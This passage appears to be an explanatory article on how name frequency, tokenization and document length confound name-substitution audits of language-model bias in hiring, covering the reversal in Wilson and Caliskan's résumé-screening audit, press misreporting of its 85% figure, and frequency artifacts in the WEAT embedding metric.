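# Name frequency and document length as confounds in measurements of language-model bias

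## How do auditors use names to test for bias, and what can confound the test?

A name-substitution audit tests for bias by changing only the name in a document and comparing the outcomes. Researchers now run such audits on language models, which can score job applications, recommend loans or suggest how urgently a patient needs care. If a résumé does better under the name Emily Walsh than under Lakisha Washington, and the two copies are otherwise identical, then the name caused the difference.

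It is easier to show that a name changed a model's output than to show which property of the name was responsible. Names that suggest different races or genders can also differ in how common they are and in how a model splits them into pieces before processing them. Either difference can change the output. The length of the document around the name can also change it, though length affects the comparison differently.

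### The résumé experiment

The method comes from the study of labour markets. By 1970, British researchers were using written applications to test employers for discrimination. Other studies sent trained pairs of people, one White and one from a minority, to interviews. But no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and the testers knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending fictitious résumés instead of people. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 of them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

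Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that signal race from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, taking those with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not identify as Black. They assigned the names to résumés at random. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 percent.

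They also considered the possibility that employers pass over any name that seems odd to them. They replied that their Black names were quite common among Black Americans, and that within each group of names the more frequent ones did not get systematically more callbacks. This reply is reasonable but not strong, because each combination of race and gender had only nine names, so they could easily have missed a moderate relation between frequency and callbacks. A name can also be common within a minority but unfamiliar to most employers.

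### The same experiment on a language model

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show why the experiment is still necessary when a program makes the decision. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only the top rating counted as a pass, but White applicants passed more often when the second-highest rating also counted. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications. So the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and changed the names, titles and pronouns to match. Across the eight models they tested, women's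 versions got moderately higher ratings than men's, and minority versions generally got higher ratings than White ones.

Later audits disagree on the direction of bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models for a yes or no on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage on five current models, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five models estimated higher average salaries for the male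 version of a résumé than for the female one. However, the versions also differed in wording, with words like "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for only a third to three fifths of the gap.

With results this small and this mixed, a modest side effect of the choice of names could account for a finding, or hide one.

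### One audit, step by step

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) clearly describes every stage of an audit. The models it tested are now old, but the procedure is still a good guide.

Gaebler and colleagues took twenty first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men) from a published database of names rated for the race they suggest. They gave every applicant the surname Williams, which nearly equal numbers of Black and White Americans have. Other auditors also use surnames to signal the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses forty first names for each of eight groups, from lists built on voter and mortgage records, and adds common surnames with strong racial associations. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group, because with a handful of names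 an auditor cannot tell an effect of the group from an effect of those particular names. It also helps to check that the models connect the names with the intended groups. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models for each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended ones in most cases more than 90 percent of the time.

Wilson and Caliskan then put each name at the top of each of 554 real résumés from nine occupations. The twenty résumés of secondary school teachers thus became 1,600 documents, one for every combination of résumé and name.

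Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe a common way to build a tokenizer. The method starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a collection of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so frequent strings end up as single tokens. The textbook chapter *Tokenizers* gives this as a design goal, with common words kept as one token and rare words split into several reusable pieces. A name's token count (the number of tokens it splits into) therefore tends to rise as the name gets rarer, though not always.

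A model's training corpus is the text it learns from, and a name's corpus frequency is the number of times its string of letters occurs in a body of text. Companies often keep their training data secret, so auditors count names in a public collection instead. In the collection Wilson and Caliskan used, "John" occurs about 222 million times and "Latisha" about 48,000 times. These counts include every use of the string. "May" occurs more often than "John", presumably because it is also a month and a verb. Population frequency, by contrast, is the number of people who have a name, and it comes from birth or voter records.

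The models in this audit did not write anything. They turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and did the same with 571 job descriptions. The score of a résumé was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the job description:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is biased towards lists with large numbers, as Singh (2024) notes when introducing the measure in *Natural Language Processing*. Dividing by the sizes |u| and |v| removes that bias. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point in the same direction, even though one is twice the size of the other. The size of a list is also called its "length", which does not mean the length of the document.

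For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the highest-scoring tenth of the résumés and compared each group's selection rate, the share of its résumés that were selected. Each résumé was in the pool under every name, so if names had no effect, the groups should have had about equal rates. They ran 27 tests for race, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had the higher selection rate in 85.1 percent of the tests, but this result reversed when the researchers used White names about as frequent in the corpus as the Black names.

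A cut-off of this kind can turn small differences in score into visible differences in selection. Résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one, so even a small effect of the name on the score may be enough to move a résumé past the cut-off.

The calculation is simpler when a model answers yes or no. Most pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit got the same answer under both names and contributed nothing to the gap. With GPT-3.5, 953 pairs got a yes for the White name only and 443 got a yes for the Black name only. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Some auditors instead divide one selection rate by the other to get the adverse impact ratio. American regulators treat a ratio of 80 percent or lower as a warning sign, and the callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment give a ratio of 67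 percent.

### Confounders, moderators and mediators

A confounder is a feature that differs between the compared groups and itself affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the group. Vohra and Ravikiran found one in their own side test of different wordings of the instructions, where their schedule had tied certain names to certain applications. The applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 on a five-point scale under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. The side test showed a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but the quality of the applications had produced nearly all of it, since the gap fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the groups on the same applications.

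A moderator changes the size of a group difference, and it can do so even when it is perfectly balanced across the groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan put equal numbers of Black and White names on strong and on weak résumés. The gap in callbacks was 2.3 percentage points among the weak résumés and 4.1 among the strong ones, since a better résumé helped White applicants more. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the gain for White names narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.056). Since résumé quality was balanced across the names, it could not have created the overall gap, but it seems to have affected its size.

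A mediator is a feature through which group membership affects the outcome. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed", and these differences were associated with differences in hiring. If a model scores a résumé lower for such wording, the wording mediates an effect of gender. A name-substitution audit cannot detect this, because the wording is the same in every version. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call their method conservative. Their models could often infer race and gender from applications without names or pronouns.

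### What pairing balances and what it leaves

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they relied on random assignment to even out the groups. An auditor of language models can do better by putting every document under every name and sending each version in a separate request. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their main test, using twelve profiles per field and forty full names, which made 480 documents per field.

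A little algebra shows what this achieves. Write the score of document d under name n as

S(d, n) = a(d) + b(n) + c(d, n)

Here a(d) is what the document contributes under any name, b(n) is what the name contributes in any document, and c(d, n) is whatever is peculiar to the combination. Now average the scores for each group of names and subtract one average from the other. Both groups have exactly the same documents, so a(d) cancels. If the model gives long résumés higher scores, that preference is part of a(d) and cancels with it. Document length therefore cannot confound a fully paired audit. (The name itself adds a token or two, but on résumés that average 1,154 tokens, as Wilson and Caliskan's did, this is a fraction of a percent.)

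Length can still affect the result through c(d, n). A name may have more effect in a document of twenty words than in one of a thousand. Length is then a moderator, and the measured gap depends on which documents the auditor chose. When the model selects the top tenth of résumés, length can also matter by affecting which résumés fall near the cut-off, since a résumé far above or below it gets the same result under any name.

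Name frequency is part of b(n), which does not cancel. Suppose one group's names are ten times as frequent as the other's, and each tenfold increase in frequency raises a score by 0.02. The audit will then show a gap of 0.02 even if the model does not use race or gender at all. Adding documents makes the estimate more precise, but it still combines the group effect with the frequency effect. Only a different choice of names, or a statistical adjustment across many names, can separate the two.

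Swapping a name also changes its spelling and token count. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapped names in short professional profiles and measured how much a search model's scores changed. The average change was 11.4 percent of the score for real names and 13.7 percent for invented strings. The comparison is rough because it used five pairs of each kind, only partly matched. It does not rule out a social component in the response to real names, but it suggests that a score change after a name swap is weak evidence of one.

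An auditor who suspects frequency can build in a control. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, wanted to know whether models link certain Chilean surnames with high social status. Elite surnames are often rare, so a comparison with common surnames might pick up mere unusualness. The study therefore added ten rare surnames with no status attached. When asked to spread 100 points over possible schools and universities, all eight models still gave the elite surnames more high-status points than the rare ones, so rarity alone did not explain the association. (The actual decisions showed no consistent advantage for elite names.)

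That control depended on finding rare surnames without the social meaning under study. Race and gender audits in the United States have more factors to separate. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that the racial signal varies from name to name and is mixed up with socioeconomic status. Frequency also depends partly on group size, since a name common within a small minority will tend to be rarer in the corpus than one equally common within the majority. Frequency would then be a mediator as well as a possible confounder, so it is an open question whether an audit should remove its effect.

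## Can the choice of names reverse an audit's result?

The choice of names reversed the result of Wilson and Caliskan's audit. One set of forty White names had a higher selection rate than forty Black names in 85.1 percent of the tests. A second set of White names, which were rarer, had a higher rate in only 22.2 percent, and the Black names had the higher rate in 51.9 percent. The résumés, job descriptions, models and Black names were the same both times.

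The models date from 2023 and 2024, so neither figure shows how hiring software behaves at the end of 2026. But the appendix lists every name with its count, so readers can check how well frequency explains the reversal. Frequency probably explains some, but not all, of it.

### Three related models and 27 tests

Wilson and Caliskan tested E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which in April 2024 were the best large open embedding models at finding relevant documents. All three are built on Mistral-7B, a general language model. Their developers trained them further on examples of queries and texts, moving each query's embedding closer to those of texts that fit it and away from those of texts that did not. GritLM's developers also continued training it to predict the next word. SFR is E5 with another round of training.

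The three models are therefore closely related, and any quirk in how Mistral-7B handles a particular name could appear in all of them. So the 27 tests for race provide much less evidence than 27 independent tests would.

Every applicant had the surname Williams. The researchers cut long résumés off at 1,300 tokens. They also wrote ten versions of the instruction that accompanies a job description, and averaged each résumé's similarity score over the ten. After selecting the top tenth for each job, they used a chi-square test to check whether the selected résumés were split between the groups more unevenly than chance would explain. With two groups of equal size, the statistic is

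χ² = (B − W)² / (B + W)

where B and W are the numbers of selected résumés with Black and with White names. A value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The result depends heavily on how many selections go into one test. For a single teaching job, the top tenth is 160 résumés, and the split has to reach 93 to 67 to be significant. If one test combines the selections for all 52 descriptions of teaching jobs, it has 8,320 selections, and a split of 4,250 to 4,070 (51.1 to 48.9 percent) is enough. Wilson and Caliskan report one result for each model and occupation, so they seem to have combined jobs in a similar way.

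Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found the same result when they applied this test to four other embedding models. On average, 3.66 percent of the tests were significant when they tested each job posting separately, and 30.68 percent were when they pooled the postings for each occupation. They attributed the increase more to the sensitivity of the measure than to any change in what the models selected.

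The 85.1 percent is the share of tests in which a White advantage was detectable, not the size of that advantage, which may have been small. In the same run, the average similarity scores of Black and White names differed significantly in only four of the nine occupations, and in one of those four, miscellaneous managers, the Black names scored higher.

### Two ways to match the same Black names

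The names came from the database of race ratings that Elder and Hayes published in 2023. It had the fewest names for Black men, so Wilson and Caliskan started with that group and took its twenty most distinctive names. They measured distinctiveness as the gap between a name's ratings, on a five-point scale, for its most likely and second most likely race. They then chose names for the other groups by their frequency in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens.

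For the main experiment, they used proportional frequency matching to reproduce the mix of names a real employer would see. White people make up 75.5 percent of the American population and Black people 13.6 percent, a ratio of about 5.5, so they looked for White names about 5.5 times as frequent in the corpus as the Black men's names. For a supplementary experiment, they used exact frequency matching and looked for White names about as frequent as the Black men's.

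The Black name Abdul occurs 10.7 million times in Dolma. The proportional rule pairs it with the White name Joe, which occurs 59.6 million times, or 5.6 times as often. The exact rule pairs it with Spencer, which occurs 10.6 million times. An auditor who compares Abdul with Joe is therefore comparing names that differ in frequency as well as race. Abdul and Spencer are about equally common, at least by this count.

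The table gives the median counts, calculated from the appendix, for each list of twenty names. The last column is for full names, such as "Joe Williams".

| Names | Median count, first name | Median count, with "Williams" |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.50 million | 430 |
| Black men | 1.83 million | 3,160 |
| White women, proportional | 10.1 million | 6,140 |
| White men, proportional | 10.1 million | 10,710 |
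| White women, exact | 1.83 million | 1,830 |
| White men, exact | 1.80 million | 2,360 |

The rules worked well for men but badly for Black women, whose names were supposed to be about as frequent as Black men's but were nearly four times rarer. As a result, White women's names were about twenty times as frequent as Black women's under the proportional rule, rather than the intended 5.5 times. Even under the "exact" rule, they were 3.7 times as frequent.

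In whole numbers, White names had the higher selection rate in 23 of the 27 tests under the proportional rule. Under the exact rule they had it in six and Black names in fourteen, with no significant difference in the other seven. Only four tests had lacked a White advantage the first time, so at least ten must have gone from a significant advantage for White names to a significant advantage for Black ones. (The paper's other figures for the proportional run, 8.6 percent for Black names and 6.3 percent for no difference, do not correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. It also reports that Black names led only with E5 and only in two occupations, which would make two tests, or 7.4 percent.)

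### Did frequency cause the reversal?

There is a fair case that name frequency caused the reversal. The researchers deliberately changed it, by a factor of about 5.5. A weaker racial signal in the second set of White names does not explain the result, because the average distinctiveness reported in the appendix is nearly the same for the proportional names (1.04) and the exact ones (1.02).

White men's and White women's names also had almost the same median frequency in the main experiment, and that comparison was the most even, with no significant difference in 15 of 27 tests. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that models respond to how common a name is. It had models choose between two names and estimated the effects of several attributes together. More popular names generally did better. Popularity contributed more to the choices than race did, and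 the order in which the names appeared contributed most. But these models were choosing between names in short prompts, and a similarity score for a whole résumé may behave differently.

A researcher can't make a name rarer, so Wilson and Caliskan had to use different names to lower the frequency. Only Courtney is in both White sets. The other 39 names changed, and so did whatever else they suggest. Half of the men's names in the exact set are pet forms ending in -y or -ie, such as Scotty, Timmy and Bennie, compared with two or three in the proportional set. A résumé headed "Timmy Williams" might score differently from one headed "Kevin Williams" because it looks less formal, and the two sets may also suggest different ages. The exact set also lists Elmer, usually a man's name, among the White women, and includes unusual spellings such as Mathew and Rebeca.

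Some of the racial labels are also open to question. Seshadri and colleagues used names that Bloomberg journalists had drawn from North Carolina voter records. Their list has Jackson as a White man's name, but in Wilson and Caliskan's study it is the most frequent of the Black men's names. Sylvester is a Black man's name on Seshadri and colleagues' list and a White man's name in Wilson and Caliskan's exact set.

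Matching names on frequency does not guarantee a match on tokens either. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined which first names have their own token in twelve tokenizers, and found that groups still differed after adjusting for a name's frequency and number of letters.

Chance could have played a part as well. Suppose each name raises or lowers a résumé's score a little for reasons that have nothing to do with race or frequency, and call the standard deviation of these effects σ. The averages of two sets of forty names will then typically differ by about

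σ × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.22σ

This difference is small, but a small difference may be enough to produce a significant result. The chi-square test doesn't account for it, because the test treats the selected résumés as the sample and the names as fixed. The differences also wouldn't average out across the 27 tests, since all of them used the same names on models from one family.

Seshadri and colleagues give some reason to think that σ is not tiny. They replaced names with others from the same racial and gender group and the same band of corpus frequency, then counted how many of the top résumés dropped out of the ranking. About as many dropped out as when the new name came from a different group. But their models were sensitive to small changes in general. In one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73 percent of the résumés out of the top five.

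### Where frequency fails as an explanation

The groups with the rarest names did not do worst, as they would have if the models simply gave higher scores to more frequent names. Black women's names were nearly four times rarer than Black men's, yet they had the higher selection rate in 66.7 percent of the tests between the two groups, while Black men's names had the higher rate in 14.8 percent.

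The racial gaps in selection do not follow the size of the gaps in name frequency either. White men's names were about 5.5 times as frequent as Black men's and led in all 27 tests. White women's names were about twenty times as frequent as Black women's but led in only 13 tests, while Black women's names led in 7.

None of this rules out a frequency effect. Gender could have the opposite effect among the Black names, and a model may penalize some of the Black men's names for another reason, such as the religion that Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad suggest. But an auditor can't predict how a group will fare from how rare its names are.

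The exact run raises a further difficulty, which seems to me the most serious one for the simple account.

The forty Black names together have a median frequency of 1.22 million. The forty exactly matched White names have a median of 1.83 million, about 1.5 times as high, mostly because the Black women's names are so rare. Black names nevertheless led in fourteen tests and White names in six, whereas frequency alone should have left White names with a small lead. A frequency effect could explain why the White advantage shrank, but something else must have put the Black names ahead. It may have been a preference for Black names at equal frequency, or something that put that particular set of White names at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan used one set of White names at each level of frequency, and using several would help to separate these possibilities.

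### Names that are also ordinary words

All of this assumes that the counts show how often each name refers to a person, but some of them are badly off. Dolma has 21.3 million occurrences of "Kenya" and only 412,000 of "Keisha", a 52-fold difference, but most occurrences of "Kenya" must refer to the country. With the surname attached, Kenya becomes the rarer name, as "Kenya Williams" occurs 588 times and "Keisha Williams" 1,029 times.

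The White names have the same problem. "May" occurs nine times as often as "Sarah", but "Sarah Williams" occurs seven times as often as "May Williams". The proportional set also includes Hope, Grant, Amber and Lily, and the exact set includes Virginia, Daisy and Brittany. Morgan, Howard, Jackson and Spencer are common surnames, so many of their occurrences are not first names. The errors are worst at the top of each list, because a string that is also a month or a state has a very high count. For instance, Jackson is matched with May under one rule and Virginia under the other, and none of the three counts is a good estimate of how often people with that first name appear in a model's training data.

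Counting full names removes most of this noise but shows that the names were less closely matched than they appeared. Abdul and Spencer have nearly equal counts as first names, but "Spencer Williams" occurs 11,108 times and "Abdul Williams" 933 times. "Mohammad Williams" occurs three times in the whole collection, while "Teddy Williams", its exact match, occurs 3,935 times. "John Williams" occurs 643,330 times, no doubt partly because of the film composer. The constant surname was meant to ensure that only the first name varied, but it also made some full names very common and others very rare.

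It isn't obvious which count an auditor should prefer. The models receive the full name, but they may respond mainly to the first name or to the tokens that make up the name. The main conclusion is the same with either count. By full-name count, the exactly matched White names are still more frequent than the Black names, with medians of about 1,900 and 1,180, so the Black lead in that run is just as hard to explain.

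### How the 85 percent figure spread

The paper lists the reversal among its main findings, stating that the matching strategy "can alter whether Black names or White names are favored". The abstract gives the 85.1 percent figure but mentions only that name frequency has an impact, and most readers will have learned of the study from even shorter accounts.

The University of Washington's press release (2024) stated that the systems preferred White names "85% of the time" and Black names 9% of the time. It said the researchers had used 120 names but omitted the result for the forty names in the exact set. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* and the trade publication HR Dive reported the same 85% figure, and the law firm Fisher Phillips based advice to employers on it. The researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and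 intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), describes the proportional rule in an appendix but does not mention the other rule.

"Of the time" also means something different from "of the tests". A reader could easily think that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant in 85 of 100 cases, but a test can be significant when the split is close to even. The gender result was misreported more badly. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred male-sounding names nearly 90 percent of the time, but the paper found that preference in 51.9 percent of the tests. Women's names were preferred in 11.1 percent, and the article seems to have counted all the other tests as favoring men, including the 37 percent with no significant difference.

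The study was still being cited in this way in 2026. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, used the comparison in which White men's names led Black men's in every test, and told human-resources managers that the bias was consistent across all the models and occupations. That is true of this one comparison under proportional matching, but not of the race tests as a whole, even without counting the exact run. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reported the results more carefully and re-analysed the study's data to describe, among other things, how severe the consequences of the screening would be.

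### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of the two matching rules on newer embedding models. Seshadri and colleagues came closest, testing two models from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral with 100 first names per group, the surname Williams and the same chi-square test. Like Wilson and Caliskan, they found that the groups were not selected equally, but the group that did best varied by model. In the top tenth of résumés, White women led for 48 percent of job postings with Cohere's model but only 5 percent with Mistral's, where White men led for 73 percent. The researchers could not tell why without access to the training data. Since they matched names on frequency only within each group, frequency could still explain some of the differences between groups.

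Other recent audits of embedding models for hiring use different signals. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, changed the grammatical gender of freelancers' profiles in five languages and left names out. They describe Wilson and Caliskan's study as the closest to their own and cite its "significant disparities", again without mentioning the reversal. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compared biographies before and after removing gendered words, and found that all nine embedding models it tested still encoded a good deal of information about gender. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) used existing benchmarks of stereotypes and biographies. These designs can't show whether a rarer set of White names would still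 change the result.

There is reason to expect that names still affect such models. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that most of the embedding models it tested rated two stories with opposite meanings but the same character name as more similar than two copies of one story with different names. If a model gives names this much weight, the choice of names could easily affect an audit.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a related problem in text-generating models, found in a much larger experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. Across 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same social group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. The experiment concerned kinds of cue rather than the frequency of names, so it does not confirm Wilson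 and Caliskan's explanation, but it makes their reversal seem less likely to be peculiar to three old models. It also means that the results of an audit with a single list of names per group may not hold for the group as a whole.

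## Can a bias metric register word frequency alone?

A widely used bias metric for word embeddings can show a bias in text that contains none, because the score depends partly on how often the words occur. An auditor can't make a name rarer without choosing a different one, but researchers who study word embeddings train small models themselves. They can therefore change how often a word occurs in the training text, or scramble the text while keeping every word's frequency, and then measure the bias again.

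Nearly all of this work uses static embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. These models are much simpler than the ones in recent hiring audits.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, Black or White faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. It uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

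The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as White and Black names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B)

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

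Here is an example with invented numbers and two names per group.

| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Greg | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Lakisha | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Jamal | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

The White names average 0.16 and the Black names 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.089, so d = 0.16 / 0.089, or about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. This effect size shows only how cleanly the two sets separate, so dividing every cosine in the table by ten would leave it unchanged. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with a single word in each target set, d takes its maximum value in one direction or the other, whatever the words are.

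WEAT tests significance by dividing the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counting how often the difference exceeds the original. Four names can be divided in only six ways, so the example could never provide convincing evidence.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. White names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. They dropped some Black names that were too rare in the corpus, but this does not match the Black and white names on frequency.

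### How frequency enters the score

Embeddings tend to place common words near other common words and rare words near other rare ones. Positive words are also more common in ordinary language than negative words. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* that a rare name may therefore end up near unpleasant words simply because both are rare.

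A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The first coordinate represents pleasantness and the second represents word frequency. The pleasant words are at (1, 0.5) and the unpleasant words, which are rarer, are at (−1, −0.5). A common name is at (0, 1) and a rare name is at (0, −1), so both are neutral in pleasantness. The common name has a cosine of 0.45 with the pleasant words and −0.45 with the unpleasant ones, which gives s = 0.89. The rare name has s = −0.89. WEAT would register a strong bias against the rare name.

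Moving the unpleasant words to (−1, 0.5) makes them as common as the pleasant ones, and both names then score exactly 0. In this simple picture, frequency distorts the result only if the names differ in frequency and the attribute words do too. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst suggest that researchers often overlook the problem because gender words tend to come in pairs of similar frequency, such as "man" and "woman".

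Cosine similarity does not remove the effect. It ignores the size of an embedding, but frequency also affects the direction. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, offer an intuition for how this happens in skip-gram, a method that learns a word's embedding by predicting the words around it. Each embedding starts at a random position and moves a little whenever its word occurs. After one pass through a scrambled text, rare words have probably barely moved. Common words have moved a lot, and because the text is random, they have all had a similar mix of neighbours, so they point in similar directions. By the last pass, the embeddings differed mainly by word frequency.

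### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

Van Loon and colleagues found out how much word frequency could matter when they tried to use WEAT to map racial prejudice. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 and assigned them to 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good model from scratch, so they trained one model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on each copy with Caliskan and colleagues' names and attribute words, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

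Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher implicit bias, as measured by the IAT. This correlation of 0.23 seemed to show that the method worked, but it fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant after controlling for the share of names in an area's tweets that were distinctively Black. Controlling for poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region barely changed it (0.22).

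The table shows the association between WEAT scores and each of the five measures of racial animus, first without controls and then with one control at a time.

| Measure | No control | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
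| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Areas where White people expressed more racial resentment had *lower* WEAT scores. This should have been a warning, because it makes little sense if the score measures hostile language. It makes more sense if the score is high wherever few Black people live. People in those areas mention Black names less often, and the rarer names end up closer to the unpleasant words in the embedding. The Black share of the population explained over half the variation in the relative frequency of Black names.

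Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations, and call the detected bias "a complete methodological artifact". Their evidence is good for implicit bias but weaker for segregation, where the coefficient lost significance but shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12. With 214 areas, the standard error of such a coefficient is at least about 0.07, so −0.12 is compatible with either no association or no change from −0.19.

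A regression also can't show by itself that the score is an artifact. People might mention Black names less often in the same places where they write about Black people more negatively, in which case controlling for frequency would remove part of a real association. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment in which only frequency could produce the score.

### Scrambling Wikipedia

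Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion tokens, with skip-gram and with GloVe, which learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. They then calculated the WEAT association s for each of 222,144 words, using eight female words such as "she" and "daughter" as A and eight male words such as "he" and "son" as B.

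Common words leaned male under both methods, and rare words leaned female under GloVe. This pattern could have come from Wikipedia itself, since common words might occur more often in passages about men.

The researchers made five scrambled copies by moving every token to a random position, which preserved each word's frequency but removed its context. In these copies, "nurse" has no more connection with "she" than "bridge" does, so an accurate metric should find no bias in any word. But embeddings trained on them still showed bias. Under both methods, the average male bias grew with word frequency and was large for words with around 10,000 or more occurrences. Under GloVe, rare words again showed a female bias.

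The likely source is the difference in frequency between the gender words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words end up closer to "he". Writing about men more than women is also a bias, as the researchers note, but counting the words is enough to measure it. They wanted the metric to measure whether men and women appear in different contexts.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues then changed the frequency of one word while leaving the rest of the text nearly unchanged. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences remained, fewer than one in a thousand. Because the deletions were random, "he" kept roughly the same mixture of neighbours. With GloVe, "war", "battle" and "art" then scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Scores for ethnicity ("African" and "European")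 and affluence ("rich" and "poor") shifted similarly. The team also found the link between frequency and similarity in all 78 combinations of method and training settings they tried on scrambled text.

A thousandfold change in frequency is extreme for a comparison between groups. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, the groups' median frequencies differed by at most a factor of twenty, although individual names differed by far more.

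These experiments show that an embedding metric can register bias where the text has none, but not that all the biases it registers in real text are spurious. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) found in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* that, on an unscrambled Wikipedia, female bias scores from GloVe and from skip-gram each had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual share of women in each occupation. Frequency alone seems unlikely to produce so close a match.

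### A metric based on counting

The same 2021 paper proposes a metric that does not use embeddings at all. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, A) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) × P(A)) ]

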